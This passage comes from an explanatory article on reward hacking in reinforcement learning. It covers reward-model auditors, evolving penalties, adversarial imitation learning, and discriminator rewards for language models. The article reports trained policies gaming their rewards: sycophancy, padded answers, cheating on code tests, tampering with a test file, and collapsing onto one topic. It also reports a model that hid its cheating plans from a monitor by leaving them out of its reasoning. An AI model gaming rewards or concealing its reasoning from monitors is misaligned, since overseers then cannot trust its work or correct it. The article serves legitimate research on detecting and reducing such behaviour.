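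Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, but in most variants the improvement levelled off after the third. Every variant still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth round. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. This takes more compute in each round but keeps the information from earlier rounds.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but discarded the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, possibly because their outputs had become so uniform that a better reward model had few alternatives to reinforce.

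### An auditor for the reward model

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to recognise when a response exploits it. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal features instead of its final score. They train it against a policy called the Hacker, which earns reward for high-scoring responses that the Auditor fails to flag.

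The Auditor then guides the training of a fresh policy. It estimates the probability a that a response is genuine, and the policy receives

reward model's score × a^γ

where γ sets the severity. In a test on responses with equally high scores, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. If γ is 2, a response with the first estimate keeps 79% of its reward and one with the second keeps 4%. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

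Beigi and colleagues compared their method with several other defences. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Sycophancy rate | Length of summaries, in tokens | Cheating on code tests | Helpfulness in the sycophancy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| None | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 |
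| Ensemble, mean score | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Every defence helped, but the others reduced helpfulness more than the Auditor did. Beigi and colleagues, who invented the Auditor, ran this comparison, so others need to repeat it. They explain the gap between the last two rows by saying that retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks every response during training. But they freeze the Auditor before that training begins, so both rewards are fixed functions that a policy could eventually learn to exploit. The Auditor's access to the reward model's internal features seems a more likely explanation.

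An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or padding also detected the other fairly well, but neither helped much against cheating on code. The method cannot help when the preference data are wrong, and it requires access to the reward model's internals, which outside providers may not offer.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a system called Dynalize, whose checks change as the policy does. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring ones and may write one new penalty. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and the policy receives

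reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system drops a penalty when the responses it samples no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. The reward models had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists and of readers. The gold measure came from separate benchmarks, which also used language-model judges.

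| Task and scale | Reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, 0 to 100 | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, 0 to 100 | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and softened the decline. Without them, about 60% of the counsellor's replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some habits spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

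The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, but two other judges also favoured the policy trained with penalties. That policy gained most on a scale for natural, unformulaic replies, from 2.52 to 3.66 late in training. Its clinical accuracy rose much less, from 3.54 to 3.73, so the penalties mainly improved the counsellor's manner.

Rare exploits disappeared within a few steps, but three common ones persisted at low rates: telling patients what they had realised before the patients said so themselves, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler.

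Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a high-scoring response with none of the listed habits beat a response with at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. In a run that added evolving penalties to the new reward model, most of the penalties described habits that were not on the first list, so retraining had apparently closed off many of the old exploits and the policy had found others.

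### Checks as part of the reward

Any check that affects the reward becomes part of what the policy optimises. A policy trained with Dynalize can increase its reward by dropping a bad habit or by disguising it so that the judge misses it, and the training algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. The OpenAI model disguised its cheating from a monitor by learning to leave its plans to cheat out of its reasoning. The policy can also try millions of outputs and get a score for each one, while the reward model and its checks are based on a limited number of human judgements.

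A check that catches an exploit only some of the time can still greatly reduce how often a policy uses it. Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit once in a million responses, the exploit scores 2 points more than an honest answer, and the KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.1. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(2/0.1), or about 485 million, so the exploit appears in 99.8% of responses. If a check catches the exploit half the time and deducts 2 points, the average gain falls to 1 point, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the exploit appears in 2% of responses.

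The protection lasts only while the optimisation stays at that strength. Halving β to 0.05 brings the exploit back to 99.8%. A fixed check therefore has to become stricter as the optimisation gets stronger. Evolving penalties can keep up for longer because each one adds a new judgement about what the policy is doing. But they depend on a reader that can recognise the exploit. This is easy when every story mentions the galaxy, and much harder when a wrong answer looks convincing even to an expert.

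## How does a discriminator work as a reward?

Unlike the reward models described so far, which learn from judgements of quality, a discriminator learns from demonstrations. These are sometimes easier to get. With the right equipment, for example, it is easier to record a person or a dog walking than to write a formula for a natural walk. The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert is acting on from the expert's behaviour.

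### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which needs no reward and trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But small errors take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to follow and the errors grow. A policy that practises with a reward inferred from the demonstrations can learn to recover from its mistakes.

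Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. Many candidates remain even after ruling out the zero reward. For example, a commuter who always takes the motorway may want to arrive early, or may just dislike traffic lights. Adding a potential-based bonus to a reward never changes the best policy, so each candidate also has infinitely many variants that fit equally well.

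One standard method, maximum causal entropy, searches for the reward under which the expert does best compared with the best competing policy, where competing policies' scores include a bonus for randomness. This is slow because finding the best competing policy for each candidate reward takes a full run of reinforcement learning.

### From an inferred reward to a two-player loop

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) found a way to skip the slow step. They proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, inferring it and then training a policy on it produces a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. An algorithm could therefore match these frequencies directly, without first inferring a reward.

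Exact matching is impractical with a limited number of demonstrations. Most combinations of state and action never appear in them, and the policy would have to avoid all of these. Ho and Ermon therefore measured the mismatch by how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart. Write D for the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. Its score is

average of log D over the expert's data + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's data

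The best achievable score equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the discriminator to raise the score and the policy to lower it:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the system records its states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a training step on these records and the expert's, which raises D for the expert's data and lowers it for the policy's.
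3. The updated discriminator scores the policy's records, and a formula turns each score into a reward.
4. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step towards higher reward, and the loop starts again.

(Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round and minimise a cost, which comes to the same thing.)

In nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid had to learn to move, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can need as few as 200 recorded expert steps but as many as 25 million steps in the environment. The paper's own version reuses old experience and needs about a tenth as many environment steps on average.

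Later comparisons were less favourable to adversarial methods. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave several imitation methods the same tuning budget on four simulated robots. The method that performed best overall replaced the trained discriminator with a fixed similarity formula, and behavioural cloning remained competitive on the simpler robots. They recommend considering non-adversarial methods first. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, found that demonstrations from artificial experts are a poor substitute for human demonstrations. Most of the results above rely on artificial experts.

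### A reward that moves with the policy

The discriminator's best output has a simple formula. Suppose a certain state and action make up a fraction p_E of the expert's data and a fraction p of the policy's. Their contribution to the score is p_E log D + p log(1 − D), which is largest when

D = p_E ÷ (p_E + p)

Suppose a state has two actions, A and B, and the expert chooses A 80% of the time while the policy chooses it 20% of the time. The best discriminator then outputs D = 0.8 for A. A common reward is the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which here equals log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The table shows how the reward changes as the policy changes.

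| How often the policy chooses A | D for A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 0.62 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| 80% (a perfect match) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.46 | −0.17 | +1.39 |

The reward for A starts high, falls to zero when the policy matches the expert, and turns negative when the policy chooses A more often than the expert does. It measures how much more often the expert takes an action than the current policy does, so it does not define a fixed goal. If the designers froze the first discriminator and trained against it, the policy would learn to choose A every time. A discriminator frozen at the perfect match would give a new policy no guidance.

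Updating the discriminator as the policy changes gives some protection against reward hacking. If the policy starts frequently producing an output that fools the current discriminator, the next update lowers the discriminator's score for that output. With a frozen reward model, the exploit would keep working. But the updates only protect against exploits that the discriminator can distinguish from expert behavior. The policy also has no incentive to improve on the expert. If A is the right action but the expert mistakenly chooses B 20% of the time, a perfect imitator will too.

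The reward is also a poor measure of progress. With a perfect discriminator, the policy's average log-odds reward equals minus its KL divergence from the expert, so it can't exceed zero on any task. With an imperfect discriminator, a rising reward may mean that the policy has improved or that the discriminator has not kept up with changes in the policy.

### Recovering a reward that lasts

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward they could keep and use elsewhere. Their method, AIRL, builds the policy's own action probability π(a|s) into the discriminator:

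D = e^f ÷ (e^f + π(a|s))

Only f is learned. When the policy matches the expert exactly, D is still 0.5, but this now requires e^f to equal the expert's action probability. In the example above, f ends at log 0.8 for A and log 0.2 for B. This gap of 1.39 preserves the expert's preference for A, even though D is 0.5 for both actions.

An f of this kind still rewards copying the expert's actions, which may be wrong in another environment. If the expert went left because a wall blocked the right, f favours going left even after somebody moves the wall. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

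f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms are a potential-based bonus, with h as the potential. They can absorb whatever depends on how the expert reached the goal, so that g is a reward for the state itself. The designers then discard h and train new policies on g.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, under several assumptions. The expert must be optimal, in a sense that allows some randomness. The true reward must depend only on the state, so it can't include a penalty for effort, for example. Each action must have a predictable result. Finally, the states must be connected well enough for the data to separate g from h. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and chains of these links must join every pair of states.

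They tested g in two altered environments. In a maze with a relocated wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In the other test, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the recovered reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's original policy scored −59, but the comparison is uneven because that policy wasn't retrained on the damaged body. A rival method for recovering rewards, which did include retraining, scored about −44.

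The recovered reward captured the goal well enough to produce a new gait, but the resulting policy scored less than half of what the true reward made possible. The state-only restriction can also lower scores when the agent and environment stay the same. On a simulated cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how the algorithm that trains the policy and the structure of the environment also affect whether the learned reward transfers.

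### Rewards that make episodes too long or too short

Designers can turn D into a reward in several ways. These are the three most common:

| Reward | When D is 0.1 | When D is 0.5 | When D is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards rise with D, but the choice between them matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, because the agent normally receives no reward after the episode ends. A positive reward at every step gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, while a negative reward at every step gives it an incentive to end the episode early.

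Kostrikov and colleagues show the first problem with three positions: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert moves from the start to the middle, then to the goal. Suppose the policy steps back from the middle to the start once before finishing. The move from start to middle makes up half of both the expert's moves and the policy's, so D is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the policy's, so D is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D is 0 for that move.

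With the reward −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The detour returns more, even though the discriminator classifies the backward step perfectly, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. This is the same failure as the bicycle that circled its starting point, although here nobody added a bonus by hand. With the log-odds reward, the first move earns 0 and the backward step earns a large negative amount, so the detour returns less than the direct route.

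Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, measured both biases in small grid worlds. In the first two tasks below, the episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. In the others, it can also end early when the agent fails, for instance by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The figures are success rates.

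| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Choose the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid the lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Log-odds | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

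With the positive reward, the agents stayed in the room until time ran out. In the third row, the discriminator was fixed at 0.5 and so contained no information about the expert, yet its constant penalty was enough to solve the empty room, where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues saw the opposite case with a simulated hopping robot, whose episodes end when it falls. Trained with a constant positive reward and no demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. A good result from an adversarial reward may therefore depend more on the reward's sign than on what the discriminator learned.

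Discriminator-Actor-Critic (Kostrikov et al.) deals with the bias by learning a reward for having finished an episode. It adds an artificial state that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves, and the discriminator scores this state like any other. If the expert finishes and the policy is slower to finish, this state is more common in the expert's data, so it earns a high reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 99 times its reward per step. In simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block, a method using the ordinary positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned to imitate them.

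Its weakness is that all endings lead to the same artificial state. An agent that opens the wrong door gets the same reward for finishing as one that opens the right door, which probably explains the 26% in the table. Jena and colleagues instead recommend the log-odds reward, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. They tested their own variant of Discriminator-Actor-Critic with three random seeds per task, but not on tasks where the aim is to survive.

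A log-odds reward can fail in tasks where an episode can end early. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy behaviour, so nearly every step earns a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues observed agents ending their episodes early to avoid it. Adding a learned reward for the finished state to AIRL's log-odds reward addresses this problem.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the task

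The best discriminator uses any difference between the demonstrations and the robot's own data, whether or not it matters for the task. Suppose a robot learns from camera images, and all the demonstrations show a red chair that is missing from the robot's workspace. The discriminator can tell the two sources apart perfectly by the chair alone, so D is near 0 for everything the robot does, good or bad, and the reward contains almost no information about the task. If the robot could reach a red chair, it might learn to fetch it to increase its reward.

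*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) shows that GAIL's discriminators exploit task-irrelevant features and that this lowers performance on the task. It also explains why the reward deteriorates as the policy gets close to the expert. At first the discriminator can use either the policy's poor behaviour or the irrelevant features. As the policy improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's, so the discriminator has to rely more on the irrelevant features. The paper's remedy is to constrain the discriminator to patterns that matter for the task.

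*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes the same mechanism and warns that the policy may settle on states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour. It regularises the discriminator towards features whose relation to the expert label holds across settings. Either way, somebody has to specify which differences matter, because the demonstrations don't contain that information.

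### Style rewards for animated characters and robots

Adversarial rewards have done well in a more limited role, where a fixed reward specifies the task and a discriminator judges only how the agent moves. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, introduced adversarial motion priors for animated characters. Their reward is

0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

The task reward might measure progress towards a target. The discriminator compares the character's transitions from one moment to the next with those in recorded motion. It learns to output 1 for recordings and −1 for the character. The style reward is 1 − 0.25(D − 1)², where D is the discriminator's output, with a floor of 0. A character that matches the recordings perfectly gets an output of 0 and a style reward of 0.75 at every step.

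The discriminator isn't given any information about the task, so the recordings don't need to show it. One character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, though each clip used in training showed only walking or only punching. But the recordings limit what the character can do. A character that had to match different target speeds achieved 90% of the maximum task reward when trained with varied clips of walking, jogging and running, but 46% when trained with walking clips alone, because it never ran.

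The policies also found exploits:

- A character that should have copied a front flip shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Peng and colleagues call this a local optimum. It is also what one would expect from a style reward that is never negative, since a fall ends the episode.
- When the discriminator did not receive the speeds of the joints, a character that should have rolled held a fixed pose on the ground.
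- With large collections of clips, characters tended to imitate a few of the movements and ignore the rest, a failure known as mode collapse.

Adding the joint speeds largely fixed the second problem. The most important component was a gradient penalty, which penalizes sharp changes in the discriminator's output near the recorded examples. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training.

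In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues applied the method to a real four-legged robot. Engineers usually make such robots move sensibly by adding many hand-written terms to the reward, but *PALo* (2025) notes that overly complex rewards can lead to unnatural movement. Escontrela and colleagues replaced 13 such terms with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion from a German Shepherd. The table gives results in simulation. Cost of transport is power divided by the product of weight and speed, and lower is better.

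| Style reward | Speed when told to go at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed when told to go at 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 14.03 | 1.61 | 5.18 |
| Hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| Motion prior | 0.36 | 1.07 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

With no style reward, the robot followed the speed commands accurately by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. This exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and would have risked damaging the real machine. Adding the motion prior stopped the vibration, even though nobody had specified that it should be avoided. The robot trained with the prior also used less energy than the one trained with hand-written terms, probably because dogs move efficiently, but it ran a little slower than commanded.

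### A robot trained on a discriminator alone

*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) trained a robot policy without a task reward. The policy had 7 billion parameters and took in images and a written instruction. In simulation, it had to put an object on a plate. The demonstrations came from a teacher, a stronger version of the same model that succeeded 93.8% of the time. The discriminator's only input was the positions of eight joints, and its demonstration data came from 12,800 moments in the teacher's attempts. The reward for each attempt was the sum of the discriminator's log-odds outputs, and a GRPO-style update compared attempts at the same task.

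Success rose from 26.2% to 76.6%, where an attempt counted as successful if the object was on the plate at any point. A method in which the teacher scores every action reached 81.6% with a fifth as many practice attempts, but it needs the teacher's probabilities, which a commercial provider may not offer. All the results come from single training runs on one task, and Zhu and Wang did not try behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations.

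In one early failed attempt, the discriminator could tell teacher from student with 99.8% accuracy, but the student policy's success rate stayed at about 25%. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy fell to between 70% and 80% did not help either. High accuracy may mean only that the discriminator has found an easily detected difference, and against a perfect imitator its accuracy would be 50%. Training finally succeeded in a run with the same discriminator recipe and a much higher learning rate for the policy, although the runs also differed in other ways. In a control run with random rewards, success during training briefly reached 42%, so a temporary rise was not evidence that the policy was learning from the teacher.

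The trained policy often failed to leave the object on the plate. It was there at the end of only 58.6% of attempts. In one recorded attempt by an earlier version, the robot put the object down correctly, then picked it up again and took it away. The discriminator has no information about the object, so it cannot distinguish an arm that has just put the object down from one in the same position that is picking it up again. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy for which the teacher scored every action had an even larger gap between how often it placed the object correctly and how often the object was still there at the end.

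## Can a discriminator alone train a language model?

Good answers are often easier to collect than judgements about them. Poetry archives and grant databases hold thousands of examples of the desired output, and developers can get more by querying a stronger model, but few of these examples come with a verifier or human comparisons. A discriminator needs only the examples. The discriminator that trained Zhu and Wang's robot received eight joint positions and no information about the object, but a discriminator for text is usually a language model, so it can read both the question and the answer and may learn whether the answer fits the question. Since late 2025, several groups have used such a discriminator as the only task reward.

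### Imitating a model that returns only text

In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher is a commercial model, they can usually get its text but not its token probabilities. The standard approach is then to fine-tune the student to predict the teacher's responses token by token. This has the same weakness as behavioural cloning, which is that the student never trains on its own responses.

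Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, add that practice with a method called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a single score. For each prompt, it scores the teacher's response y_T and the student's response y_S, and its loss is

−log σ(D(y_T) − D(y_S)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

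This is the Bradley–Terry loss that trains an ordinary reward model, except that the teacher's response always counts as the winner, so nobody has to judge which response is better. The student's reward is D(y_S), and GRPO compares the rewards of eight student responses to each prompt. The teacher's response therefore affects the student only through the discriminator's training.

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the prompts came from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o compared each student's responses with its own and scored them on a scale where 50 means equal quality. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. Human raters also preferred GAD's responses, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

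However, the GAD student's responses averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than the teacher's 329. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so length may account for part of the score. It is also surprising that training did not remove this difference, since length is one of the easiest ways for the discriminator to tell the student from the teacher.

Ye and colleagues also tested what happens when the discriminator stops learning. They fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes through the data, then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps the student began to hack the reward, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

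This probably happened because the frozen discriminator had trained only on responses of ordinary length and so had not learned how to score very long ones. A discriminator that keeps training soon sees long responses labelled as the student's, which helps correct the problem. The correction was incomplete, however, because the co-trained student still gave longer answers. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to evaluate partly by whether its response length was acceptable, so preventing this exploit still depended in part on human judgment.

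### A critic that can declare a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) replace the numerical score with a written judgement. Their method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reads the question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The rewards on the mathematical tasks were as follows:

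| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the policy's answer is as good as the expert's and the critic cannot tell them apart. If the critic had to choose, it would be right half the time, and the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random. Training would then arbitrarily reinforce some good answers and suppress others. With the tie option, the critic receives 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0.5 on average for guessing, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy then receives a reward of 0.6 for each tie.

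Cai and colleagues compared RARO with fine-tuning on the same expert answers and with training on a verifier's reward. The tasks included a version of Countdown in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, a collection of varied mathematics problems called DeepMath, and poetry writing. For poetry, GPT-5 compared the policy's poem with a published one on the same theme.

| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
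|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Wins against published poems, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO came closer to the verifier on Countdown, where checking an expression takes a line of arithmetic, than on DeepMath, where checking an answer may mean solving the problem. This is expected if the reward is only as good as the critic's ability to check answers. In a DeepMath run, about 70% of the critic's verdicts were ties, although the smallest trained model answered only 41.3% of test problems correctly. Many of those ties were therefore probably between a right answer and a wrong one.

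Removing the tie option lowered that model's accuracy to 38.6%, but each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the drop could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the critic's written reasoning helps. Without it, the critic declared a tie every time, the policy had nothing to learn from, and the best accuracy was 35.9%. Scoring each answer without the expert's answer beside it gave noisier rewards and an accuracy of 36.9%.

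The critic was still useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. A discriminator paired with a perfect imitator could not do this, because it would be unable to tell the answers apart.

RARO needed more training steps than training with a verifier, and each step took 15% to 32% longer. On poetry, the rewards of both the policy and the critic fluctuated during training. The policy's score on held-out prompts also fluctuated, although that score rose overall.

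### Matching a verifier without training on one

The strongest results so far come from Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses separate language models as the generator and the judge, so that the judge can be much larger:

1. The generator writes its reasoning and a final answer, several times for each prompt.
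2. The judge reads the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. It outputs one token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one.
3. The generator's reward is the probability that the judge gives to A. Badly formatted responses earn 0.
4. GRPO updates the generator, with a KL penalty.
5. The judge trains on reference answers and the generator's latest answers, and the loop starts again.

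The references contain no reasoning, so the generator has to find reasoning that leads to convincing answers. The researchers chose the probability over the log-odds because it cannot exceed 1, which keeps training more stable.

A judge might learn to check correctness without anyone labelling an answer wrong. For example, the product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652. Early on, the judge could identify many generated answers just by checking whether they end in 2 and are close to 7 million. Once the generator gets these features right, the judge has to use the middle digits to distinguish generated answers from the references.

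Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with verifiers, which they used for evaluation but not for RAL's reward. One was Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which the model can also edit the test file. Another was to work out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structure. For example, the SMILES for ethanol is CCO, and the correct answer is C₂H₆O. The figures are average verifier scores out of 100 for Countdown-Code and accuracies for the other two tasks.

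| Task and generator size | Fine-tuning on references | Verifier reward | RAL, judge the size of the generator | RAL, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, 0.6 billion | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4 billion) |
| Countdown-Code, 1.7 billion | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32 billion) |
| Molecular formulas, 8 billion | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32 billion) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks. Its small leads there are within the margin of error, and its runs were longer than the verifier's.

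RAL clearly outperformed the verifier on molecular formulas. The verifier gave only right-or-wrong rewards, so a group of eight wrong formulas provided no learning signal. The judge could score a nearly correct formula above a wild guess, so many more groups provided one. But ordinary fine-tuning beat both by a wide margin, so reinforcement learning was a poor choice for this task, at least with these settings.

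The phrase "reference samples alone" in the title slightly overstates the result. The judge's prompt for Countdown-Code also gave the rules of the game, including that a valid solution must reach the target. The references came from GPT-5.5, and the researchers had used a program to discard invalid ones. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can replace the verifier during training, given clean references and a description of the task, but not that a judge would work with references nobody had been able to check.

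The generator rarely tampered with the Countdown-Code test file. The judge's input included a line stating whether the response had changed that file, and none of the references had changed it, so tampering would have made the generator's responses easy to distinguish from the references. The generator's training also included no examples of cheating, and most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without such examples did not learn to hack either. If the references had contained hacks, as the solutions from o4-mini did, the judge might have rewarded them.

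### How large should the discriminator be?

In RAL, larger judges gave better rewards. On Countdown-Code, performance plateaued or declined with the smaller judges, while runs with the 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the generator's size, overtook the verifier runs after 4,000 steps. The larger judges' scores also more closely tracked how far a wrong answer was from the right one.

GAD gave the opposite result. Roughly doubling the discriminator's size lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter student from 48.9 to 47.8 and that of a 7-billion-parameter student from 50.8 to 50.5. Ye and colleagues concluded that the discriminator and student should be evenly matched.

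The tasks probably explain the difference. A product or a formula leaves almost no room for style, so a more capable discriminator can only use its extra ability to check the answer. A chat response has many small features that distinguish GPT-5 from a small student, and a larger discriminator can find more of them without learning anything about quality. RAL also limits how often the discriminator learns, which may let it use a large one that would otherwise be too strong.

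### A frozen judge and 125 abstracts about oysters

Bou and colleagues also compared frozen and co-trained judges in open-ended writing. They asked an 8-billion-parameter generator for a plausible research abstract, without naming a field. All 5,000 reference abstracts were medical or biomedical, so the generator could learn the field only through its reward.

The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had two advantages over the co-trained judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Haiku's prompt identified the real abstracts as medical and biomedical, while the Qwen model had no description of the field. Haiku also received a real abstract next to each generated one, while the Qwen model received one abstract at a time. The generator earned a reward of 1 if Haiku picked its abstract as the real one, and 0 otherwise.

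Against Haiku, the reward rose steadily while the abstracts became more alike. At the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording differed, but two that the researchers picked at random both described a 28-day experiment on oysters with an average shell length of 57.2 millimetres, and both earned the full reward.

The subject was not biomedical by the researchers' definition, which excludes environmental toxicology. They measured how many abstracts were biomedical using Haiku with a different prompt. The same model could therefore identify the wrong field when prompted to check for it, but did not use that information when choosing which abstract was real.

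With the co-trained judge, almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity, measured by the average distance between numerical representations of their meaning, fell and then returned to about its original level.

A fixed judge that scores abstracts one by one cannot penalise repetition. If it mistakes one generated abstract about oysters for a reference, it will do the same with a thousand. Retraining lets the judge penalise repetition, because when oyster abstracts are common among the generated examples and rare among the references, it learns to treat the topic as evidence that an abstract was generated.

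The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing, because Haiku was also a different model, had never trained on the references and gave all-or-nothing rewards. GAD's test isolates it better, because both of its discriminators learned from the teacher's and the student's responses. The trained model wrote excessively long responses in one experiment and kept to a single topic in the other, and in both the frozen judge kept rewarding the exploit.

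### Discriminators that become too strong

A discriminator that identifies nearly every output as generated gives the policy little guidance. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even tiny differences between scores affect training, but if all the responses are obviously generated, those differences may be mostly noise.

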